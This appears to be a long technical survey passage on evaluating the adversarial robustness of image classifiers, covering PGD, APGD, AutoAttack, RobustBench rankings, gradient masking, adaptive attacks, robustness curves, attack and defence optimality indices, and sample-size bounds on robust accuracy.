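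PGD's fixed step size is another weakness, because large steps overshoot and small ones may never get far from the starting point. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein also introduced, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size and the best loss have both stayed the same since then. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. It also uses momentum, which means that each move keeps part of the previous one.

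Croce and Hein compared these choices on 43 networks. The table gives average robust accuracy, and lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Reversed margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by four to six points, and using automatic steps lowered it by one or two. The reversed margin and DLR had nearly equal averages, but on individual networks the reversed margin was as much as 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

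Doldo and colleagues dispute the advantage of automatic step sizes because their fixed-step PGD was far stronger than APGD with cross-entropy on several networks. On XCiT-L12, a robust CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 59.05% under fixed-step PGD and 70.09% under APGD. Most of that gap probably comes from how they set up APGD, since Melis and colleagues ran it with the same loss on the same network and measured a robust accuracy of no more than about 60%.

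### AutoAttack

An evaluator who can choose the loss, step size and number of restarts can easily choose badly, and someone testing their own defence has little reason to keep looking for better settings. Established attacks also miss some of the same weaknesses. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents an attack that doesn't rely on gradient ascent. It computes the exact smallest ℓ2 change that succeeds within one on/off pattern of the network's ReLU units, then samples nearby patterns to look for a smaller change. PGD and two other leading attacks had overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, in some cases by a large margin.

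Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust.

| Component | Method | What it needs from the network |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | APGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | Gradients |
| APGD-T | APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients |
| FAB-T | A minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, aimed at nine wrong classes | Gradients |
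| Square | Random changes to square patches of the image, kept when they raise the loss, with up to 5,000 tries | Scores only |

The four attacks run in this order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Square is a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Attacks that use gradients are white-box attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They noted that even researchers who try to follow published guidelines on testing defences can evaluate them poorly. Because AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of attacks, it also lets readers compare figures from different laboratories. The papers behind it had about 2,500 citations by the end of 2023, according to *A Curious Case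 of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024).

Melis and colleagues switched the ensemble's components on and off for three ordinary robust networks and found that FAB-T and Square added practically nothing after the two APGD attacks. On a fourth network, whose defence relied on gradients being useless to an attacker, Square raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Square is therefore worth running mainly because an evaluator can't always tell in advance which kind of network is being tested.

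Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### The public ranking

The leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and ranks more than 120 models. It also accepts results from other attacks, and aims to list the best known robustness figure for each model. *RobustBench* restricts entry to defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

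These are its leaders for the two standard ℓ∞ budgets. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, Bunzel noted in July 2026.

| Images and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L trained with the MIMIR method (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

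Bunzel's comparison ranks a different method, MeanSparse, first on both datasets, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. *RobustBench* lists the same two models about two and three points lower, at 73.10% and 58.92%, which is enough to move them to second and third place. Bunzel used AutoAttack results, so the lower figures probably come from stronger attacks.

### Gradient masking and randomised defences

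Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Layers that round pixel values do this, as the dispute over CLEVER showed, and so do overly large scores when the attack uses cross-entropy loss. Randomness can have a similar effect. If a defence picks one of several networks at random each time, a step that raises the loss on one network may lower it on the next. Attackers usually counter this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step.

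Boytsov and colleagues showed that masking can also arise in a smooth, fully differentiable network with no suspicious parts. They froze a trained classifier and placed a small image-cleaning network in front of it. They then trained this front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data. The front end hardly altered the images, yet PGD almost stopped working.

To get round it, they computed the gradient as though the front end weren't there, much as CLEVER's developers had done for rounding layers. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The table shows approximate accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

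| ResNet-18 classifier | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the front end | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| With the front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice among three, all with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Square needs no gradients, so it immediately exposed the single network's weakness. Choosing at random among three networks defeated Square too, because a rise in the loss could then come from either the patch or a change of network.

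Boytsov and colleagues then used classifiers that already had some adversarial training. A random ensemble of three kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17 points above the best entry on RobustBench. Its accuracy was only 18.2% when they computed the adversarial examples on a classifier without its front end. RobustBench would not accept a randomised model, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one and would see only a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss.

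Randomness alone doesn't explain this result, because AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles without front ends, even when the three networks had different designs. On one of these ensembles, accuracy was 64% under plain PGD and 29% under AutoAttack, which averages over the random draws.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

BPDA worked because Boytsov and colleagues knew what the front end did. An attack designed around the details of a particular defence is called adaptive. Boytsov and colleagues built their defence as a demonstration, but adaptive attacks have also broken defences that researchers proposed in earnest.

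A prominent recent defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", uses noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. It had withstood several leading attacks. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which seemed to be further evidence that the network had learned sensible features. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) traced the apparent robustness to randomness and gradient masking. Adapted attacks lowered robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from a corrected version, because the evaluators' first attack had a bug.

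Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested systems that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Under adaptive attacks, the robust accuracy of one system, Hyperprior, collapsed, while two others that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little. The scores of those two are now better supported, because several attempts to get round the likely masking have failed.

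Adaptive attacks take expert time, and no one can standardise them fully because each depends on the defence. It is therefore practical to run AutoAttack first and adapt afterwards, particularly when a defence has random parts or processes the image before classifying it.

### Signs of a weak attack

Certain simple checks can reveal a failing search even when nobody yet knows a better one.

At a very large budget, the attack should succeed on every image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace a picture with any other picture, so robust accuracy must be 0% unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, applied this check to ResNet-20. One multi-step attack still left 16% accuracy at the maximum budget, so it must have missed adversarial images that existed. The networks with front ends failed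 the same check, because their accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and never reached zero.

Adding steps to an attack should eventually stop lowering the measured robust accuracy. If 1,000 steps give a clearly lower robust accuracy than 100, then 100 were too few, and 1,000 may be too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows current practice by plotting robust accuracy for PGD runs of 1 to 200 steps. But a weak attack can also produce a flat curve, as can an attack with no usable gradient. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD typically levels off after a few steps, often below what APGD can reach.

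Gradient attacks should beat random search because they have more information. Boytsov and colleagues compared PGD with a version that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD with true gradients reduced accuracy to 42%, and the version with estimated gradients reduced it to 53%. On the ResNet-18 with a front end, however, PGD left accuracy at 88%, while Square, a random-search attack, reduced it to 1%. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, screens for this problem before the main evaluation, using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results.

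These checks can show that an attack is too weak, but passing them doesn't prove that it is strong enough. The gradient attacks left one randomised ensemble with 92.4% accuracy, and Square lowered this only to 90.8%. A gap of 1.6 points would raise little suspicion, yet the ensemble's accuracy later fell to 18.2%.

### Stopping when the search repeats itself

Robust images take the most computation to attack. When PGD succeeds on an image, it usually needs only a few steps, but on a robust image it uses every step allowed, and common advice is to allow 1,000 or more. Doldo and colleagues noticed that in many of those steps PGD revisits points it has already tried.

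For example, with a budget of 0.05 on the two-pixel classifier, the first step gives δ = (−0.05, 0.05), and the output is still "cat". The second step gives (−0.10, 0.10), which the projection returns to (−0.05, 0.05), and every later step does the same.

Longer cycles arise when a fixed step jumps over a peak. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel value changes by 0.01, but the step is 0.02. At 0 the gradient points up, so the first step takes the change to 0.02. There the gradient points down, so the next step returns the change to 0. Doldo and colleagues found many cycles of two on the edge of the budget, and some of four or more.

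To detect a cycle, the program stores a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of each change. If a hash repeats, the program stops and records a failed attack. Two different changes could have the same hash, but this is very unlikely.

Stopping plain PGD once a change to the image recurs doesn't affect the result, because each change determines the next. Continuing would only repeat a sequence of changed images that the classifier has already labeled correctly. This argument requires a fixed step size, no momentum and a deterministic classifier. It doesn't apply to APGD, whose moves also depend on earlier ones.

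PGD gave the same robust accuracy with and without cycle detection on all twelve networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, but the amount of computation that cycle detection saved varied widely. The table shows five of the networks, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image.

| Network and images | Robust accuracy | Steps without detection | Steps with detection | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
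| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 91% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem, ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 42% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 5.9 million | 0.3 million | 95% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 6.2 million | 3.4 million | 46% |
| A hybrid of two networks, CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 2% |

For half of the robust images on ConvNeXt-L, a cycle appeared within 82 steps. The percentage of time saved was usually close to the percentage of steps saved. On the hybrid network, where cycles were rare, checking for them made the run about 2% slower. An evaluator can also use the saved steps for new random starts.

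Cycle detection reduces the compute PGD needs but doesn't make it stronger, so its value depends on how close plain PGD comes to the best attacks. Doldo and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD was within 1 percentage point of RobustBench's figures for four of five ImageNet networks, within 3 points for CIFAR-10 and within 7 for CIFAR-100. They suggest that fixed-step PGD may be more accurate on higher-dimensional images. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so something other than dimension must also affect the gap. The ImageNet exception was MixedNUTS, which blends a robust network with an ordinary one. Its accuracy under PGD was 67.52%, while RobustBench lists 58.50%.

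## Why several perturbation budgets are tested

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the fraction of images whose adversarial distance exceeds 8/255. An image with a distance of 9/255 counts the same as one at 60/255, and an image at 7/255 counts the same as one that the classifier mislabels without any attack. Testing more budgets recovers some of this lost information and can change which of two classifiers looks more robust.

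### The robustness curve

Let F(ε) be the share of images whose adversarial distance is at most ε. Statisticians call F the distribution function of the distance. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget, so it is one minus that function:

RA(ε) = 1 − F(ε)

The five invented images from earlier have adversarial distances of 0, 2/255, 5/255, 7/255 and 12/255. Their curve drops by 1/5 at each of these distances and is flat between them.

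| Budget ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 2/255 | 80% |
| From 2/255 to just under 5/255 | 60% |
| From 5/255 to just under 7/255 | 40% |
| From 7/255 to just under 12/255 | 20% |
| 12/255 and above | 0% |

With thousands of images the steps are too small to see. The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises.

The area under the curve equals the average adversarial distance, because each of the five images adds a bar of height 1/5 and length equal to its distance. Here the average is 26/5, or 5.2, in units of 1/255. An attack can overestimate a distance but never underestimate it, so the measured curve for the images tested lies on or above the true one at every budget.

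### When two classifiers swap places

Call the classifier in this example A. Suppose classifier B also mislabels the lorry but has an adversarial distance of 6/255 for each of the other four images.

| Budget ε | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 60% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 0% |

An evaluator who tests only at 4/255 will prefer B, and one who tests only at 8/255 will prefer A. Both have measured correctly.

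*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the whole function instead of picking one budget. It plotted the share of errors, so its curves rise where the ones here fall. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget. It also measured the error rates of five small CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets. The table converts these error rates to robust accuracy.

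| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on adversarial examples) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| A loss designed for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wider margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wider margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Of the four methods meant to improve robustness, adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. This ranking is based on upper bounds from PGD with a software library's standard settings, so a stronger attack might change some of the order.

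Risse and colleagues also proved that the ranking of two classifiers at a few budgets doesn't determine their ranking at others. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. The proof uses artificial data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

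For current defences, the best evidence comes from *Adversarial Frontiers*, a 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues. They tested 20 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet on 1,000 images each, and ranked them at ten budgets using AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

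Some of these changes in ranking mean little. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, for example, two models had robust accuracies of 53.9% and 53.8%, a difference of one image in 1,000. Other changes are substantial. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scored 71.1% and another trained against three norms at once scored 58.9%, but their order reversed at larger budgets.

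### Finding the whole curve in one run

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD shows only whether it succeeded on each image at that budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image and records the size of that change. After one run on each image, the evaluator can calculate robust accuracy at any budget as the share of images whose recorded change is larger than the budget.

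Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced a minimum-norm attack called FMN. It works like PGD with a budget that changes during the run:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the altered image.
2. If no change has succeeded yet, estimate the remaining distance to a wrong label by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient. Set the budget to the size of the current change plus this estimate.
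3. If the current change succeeds, record it if it is the smallest so far, then reduce the budget by a small fraction.
4. If the current change fails but an earlier one succeeded, raise the budget by a small fraction.
5. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, project the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range, and return to step 1.

The fractions in steps 3 and 4 shrink during the run, so the altered image crosses back and forth over the boundary between labels in smaller and smaller moves.

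The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how the estimate in step 2 works. Its margin on the original image is 0.2 and its gradient is (2, −1). For ℓ∞ budgets, the size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute values, 3, so the estimate is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Because the classifier is linear, this is exactly its adversarial distance, which is why PGD succeeded with a budget of 0.08 and failed with 0.05. In a deep network the estimate is only a starting point, and FMN can get stuck like PGD, so its result is still an upper bound on the adversarial distance.

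The alternative is to repeat a fixed-budget attack at different budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) drew its curves this way, using a binary search over the budget ε for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that starts ℓ∞ attacks at 1/255 and doubles the budget until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest failed budget and the smallest successful one, until it has made ten attempts.

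Suppose an image's distance is 5/255 and the attack succeeds whenever the budget is at least that large. In units of 1/255, the attack fails at budgets of 1, 2 and 4, succeeds at 8, 6 and 5, then fails at 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and 4.9375. This places the distance between 4.94/255 and 5/255, but the ten attempts must share the computation that one minimum-norm run could have used.

If an evaluator instead runs a fixed-budget attack separately at each ε, measured robust accuracy can even rise as ε grows, because the attack may miss a successful change at a large budget that it found at a small one. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) observed a similar failure in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. With a budget of 20 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the ImageNet images that one network had labelled correctly.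 When they also forbade any pixel value to change by more than 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75%. The first search could have made any change the stricter rule allowed, so it must have missed many successful ones. An evaluator can correct the curve by carrying successes forward, so that a change that works at 4/255 also counts at 8/255, whatever the separate run at 8/255 finds.

### The attack frontier

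Different attacks work best on different images. Cinà and colleagues therefore ran a large pool of attacks and kept the smallest successful change any of them found for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the curve drawn from the sizes of these changes the attack frontier, which is the lowest curve that the pool's results support.

The frontier makes it possible to score a single attack. The area under an attack's curve won't do as a score by itself, because, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, it depends on the classifier's clean accuracy. Cinà and colleagues corrected for this with an index that they called local optimality, now also known as the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

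AOI = (RA(0) × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (RA(0) × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. The product RA(0) × ε₀ is the area of the rectangle that would lie under the curve of an attack that changes nothing. The AOI is the area an attack removes from this rectangle, divided by the area the whole pool removes. It is 0 for an attack that changes nothing and 1 for one that matches the frontier.

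Suppose two attacks, P and Q, give these results for classifier A, in units of 1/255.

| Image | True distance | Attack P | Attack Q | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ship | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Frog | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Dog | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Area up to 12 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The frontier reaches zero at 12, so the rectangle has an area of 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The pool removes 9.6 − 5.6 = 4.0 of this area. P removes 3.8, so it scores 3.8 / 4.0 = 95%, and Q removes 3.2, so it scores 80%. Running both attacks scores 100% by definition.

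But a perfect attack would remove 4.4, so P and Q together achieve only 91% of what is possible. Both missed the smallest changes for the cat and the frog. The index can't detect a mistake that every attack in the pool makes, and outside an invented example nobody has the column of true distances to check against.

The error can be far larger than this. The network with an image-cleaning front end, described in the previous section, had 88% accuracy under PGD but 0% under an adapted attack. If a pool contained only attacks that the front end blocks, the pool's frontier would be almost as misleading as the result of any single attack in it, and a useless attack could score close to 100%.

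Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. No attack reached an average score of 100% in any norm. The targeted and untargeted versions of APGD scored highest for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, at 97.6% and 97.5%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so a binary search over budgets can compete with a purpose-built minimum-norm method.

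Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed much more than good attacks differed from each other. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in ART, a popular library. The ART version by default made five random starts instead of one, and used up its queries before trying the smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version 97%, apparently because they used different losses. Readers therefore cannot judge how tight a bound is from the attack's name alone.

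### Dividing a fixed number of queries

Running every attack in a pool to its limit takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for a combination that would need less and still come close to the frontier. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and an adaptation of APGD. Most could also start from five random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries.

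They chose the combination with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best next step without looking further ahead:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its allowance to each higher multiple of 100.
3. Divide the resulting gain in average AOI by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the increase with the best ratio, and repeat until the total is spent or nothing helps.

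An increase that adds 0.6 points for 300 queries therefore ranks above one that adds 1 point for 1,000. The algorithm may miss the best combination, but checking every combination would take far too long. Scionis and colleagues saved its choices at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. An evaluator can start with the 4,000-query set and extend the same run later.

For ℓ∞ budgets, the 4,000-query set uses 2,400 queries for APGD with the DLR loss, 800 for APGD with cross-entropy and 800 for FMN. The algorithm selected the attacks using 17 defences, and the researchers tested the selection on the other 13. Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average AOI on those 13 from 97.83% to 98.94% under ℓ1, from 98.83% to 99.56% under ℓ2, and from 99.29% to 99.57% under ℓ∞. Scores on the two groups of defences differed by at most 0.4 points, so the selection was not fitted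 to particular networks.

The comparison with AutoAttack is closer than it looks from the headline results. These numbers show on how many of the 13 defences the 12,000-query set did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve (AOI) | At the standard budget | Average difference at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower robust accuracy |
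| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new sets are clearly stronger than AutoAttack under ℓ2. For one ImageNet model at a budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query set, so AutoAttack's bound was at least 4.8 points too high.

Under ℓ∞, the norm that most evaluations use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the budget it was run for. Its lower score over the whole curve is weak evidence against it, because the average AOI difference was about a third of a point and Scionis and colleagues reconstructed AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten budgets. The frontier also came from the same pool as the new sets and did not include AutoAttack's successes.

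All the attacks in the pool need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients. AutoAttack includes one attack that works without them, so it is the safer choice for an unfamiliar defence.

### Ranking defences by the whole curve

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) turns each curve into a single number. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest adversarial distance that any classifier in the comparison achieves. These distances define the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary classifier that does as well on every image as the best real one. Then

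DOI = area under the classifier's curve ÷ area under the defence frontier

For classifiers A and B, the largest distances are 0, 6, 6, 7 and 12, with an average of 6.2. A's average is 5.2 and B's is 4.8. Dividing each by 6.2 gives scores of 84% for A and 77% for B.

The DOI ranks classifiers by their average measured adversarial distance, because each area is an average distance and all the classifiers in a comparison share the same denominator. Adding a very robust classifier lowers the scores of the others but does not change their order.

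The index can separate classifiers that look equal at one budget. The two ImageNet models that differed by one image at 4/255 had ℓ∞ scores of 75.0% and 83.9%, so the second model's average distance was about 12% larger. Conversely, the two CIFAR-10 networks that were 12 points apart at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 had nearly equal scores, with 60.4% for the one that looked weaker at that budget and 59.5% for the other.

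Computing the DOI doesn't require choosing a budget, but an average distance gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance found. If the dog's distance rose from 12/255 to 22/255, A's average would rise from 5.2 to 7.2, although A's robust accuracy would stay the same at every budget below 12/255. Someone who cares only about barely visible changes may reasonably prefer robust accuracy at a small budget.

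The evaluator also still has to choose a norm. The table gives the places of three networks among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences.

| Norm used in training | Place under ℓ1 | Place under ℓ2 | Place under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| ℓ2 | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| ℓ∞ | 14th | 16th | 1st |

Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting weak candidates early with the set of attacks that needs the least compute. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. Stopping early saves two thirds of the queries and is a sensible way to compare the two defences under the same attacks. Scionis and colleagues also conclude that the new defence is less robust, but the comparison doesn't prove this, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound.

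### The case for a single budget

Researchers who test a new classifier at RobustBench's standard budget can compare it with years of earlier results. If everyone chose their own budgets, researchers could pick the ones that make their method look best.

Testing a single budget also takes fewer queries, especially for weak classifiers, because AutoAttack drops each image once an attack succeeds. Across the 13 defences, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 6,691 queries per image at the standard ℓ∞ budget, while the new sets used 4,000 to 12,000 for a whole curve.

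The most important argument is that large budgets may not matter, because a classifier should change its answer once a perturbation is big enough to alter what the picture shows. Risse and colleagues looked for this limit by measuring how close images of different classes come to each other. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest such pair was 0.27 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The picture halfway between them is 0.135, or about 34/255, from each. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so it can't be robust on both images at that budget. A budget that is modest for one dataset can be too large for another. For German traffic signs the smallest distance was 0.07, which puts the limit for that pair at about 9/255, while for handwritten digits the smallest distance was 0.88.

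Even a budget of 8/255 may be too large for some CIFAR-10 images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small test in which people classified attacked images that had fooled its best network. The results suggest that human performance, too, would level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. If so, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to give some images labels that people would reject.

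These arguments support having a standard budget, but they don't justify testing only that one. If only one budget is tested, researchers may train for it. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for two networks that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a collection of clothing images. The slope of both curves changed at about that budget, which they read as a possible sign that training had moved the boundary just beyond the tested distance. Testing other budgets would reveal such a pattern, and the objection about changed meaning doesn't apply to budgets below the standard one.

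Very large budgets are still useful for checking the attack, as the previous section described. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image.

### Choosing the budgets

Testing a classifier at a given budget tells us little if the attack succeeds on almost every image or almost none. Shirian and colleagues had this problem with ℓ1 budgets on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 4, APGD succeeded on 96% of the images that an undefended network had labelled correctly, but on only 8.65% for a network trained to resist ℓ1 changes.

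They therefore chose two budgets for each robust network so that success would be neither close to total nor close to zero.

| Network | Images | ℓ1 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended networks | CIFAR-10 | 2 and 4 |
| Trained against ℓ1 changes | CIFAR-10 | 4 and 12 |
| Trained against three norms at once | CIFAR-10 | 4 and 12 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | CIFAR-10 | 2 and 4 |
| Undefended networks | ImageNet | 10 and 20 |
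| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | ImageNet | 20 and 255 |

Networks can't be ranked using results at different budgets, so Shirian and colleagues kept a shared reference budget for comparisons, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. They also tested robust networks at additional budgets, but interpreted those results only within each network.

A minimum-norm attack removes most of the guesswork in choosing budgets. For AutoAttack's curves, Scionis and colleagues took the distances on each model's attack frontier, used nine percentiles of them as budgets, and added the standard budget as a tenth. Percentiles place the budgets where the classifier's robust accuracy is falling. For classifier A, budgets of 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 8/255 would each give a different robust accuracy, but 13/255, 20/255 and 30/255 would all give zero.

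## How many images an average needs, and what they cost to attack

Evaluators measure robust accuracy on a finite set of images, as Doldo and colleagues point out, but people usually want to know a classifier's average robust accuracy on photographs that nobody has tested yet. A few thousand randomly chosen images are enough to estimate that average to within about two percentage points, whatever their resolution, but attacking them takes most of the compute.

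### The sampling error of robust accuracy

Let m be the number of test images. At a fixed budget, each robust image counts as 1 and every other image as 0. The average of these m numbers is the robust accuracy of the sample. Its expected value is RA, the robust accuracy over the whole data distribution.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of a random sample strays far from its expected value. If the images are independent draws, then for any positive t

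P[sample average − RA ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2mt²)

The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a positive number s. The sample average is too high by t or more exactly when exp(s × the sum of the m deviations from RA) is at least exp(smt). A positive quantity with average value A reaches the level B with probability at most A/B, so the probability is at most the average of the exponential divided by exp(smt).
2. Because the images are independent, the average of the exponential is a product of m averages, one for each image. Each of them is at most exp(s²/8), because a number that stays between 0 and 1 can't vary much around its mean.
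3. The bound is therefore exp(ms²/8 − smt). It is smallest when s = 4t, which gives exp(−2mt²).

The same bound holds for averages that are too low, so the probability of an error of t or more in either direction is at most 2exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability q and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2/q) ÷ (2m))

For 95% confidence, q is 0.05 and ln(2/q) is 3.69. The error is then 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.4 points for 10,000.

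Neither the pixel count n nor the intrinsic dimension k appears in the formula, because each image contributes a single 0 or 1 whether it is 32 × 32 or 400 × 400. Higher resolution may change a classifier's robust accuracy, but it doesn't change how many images are needed to estimate it.

Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious, because it allows for the most variable case. For 10,000 images and a robust accuracy of 75%, it gives an error of 1.4 points, while the usual normal approximation gives 0.85. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of sample-size bound to language models and calls it conservative. The paper also uses the bootstrap, which resamples the results many times to estimate how much their average varies. With 200 examples, the bootstrap gave errors of 5.5 to 6.9 points, compared with 9.6 from Hoeffding's inequality.

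### From the test images to the whole distribution

An attack reveals only the share of images that survive it, which is at least the share that are truly robust. Combining this with the sampling error gives

RA(ε) ≤ truly robust share of the sample + t ≤ share that survives the attack + t

Only one direction of error matters here, so t can be slightly smaller:

t = √(ln(1/q) ÷ (2m))

At 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 points for 1,000 images and 1.2 points for 10,000. The first inequality holds with 95% probability, and the second always holds. The bound is valid even if the attack is weak or the evaluator tuned it on the same images, because the truly robust share depends only on the classifier and the images. For example, the leading CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% on 10,000 images, so its robust accuracy over the whole distribution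 would be at most about 74.9%.

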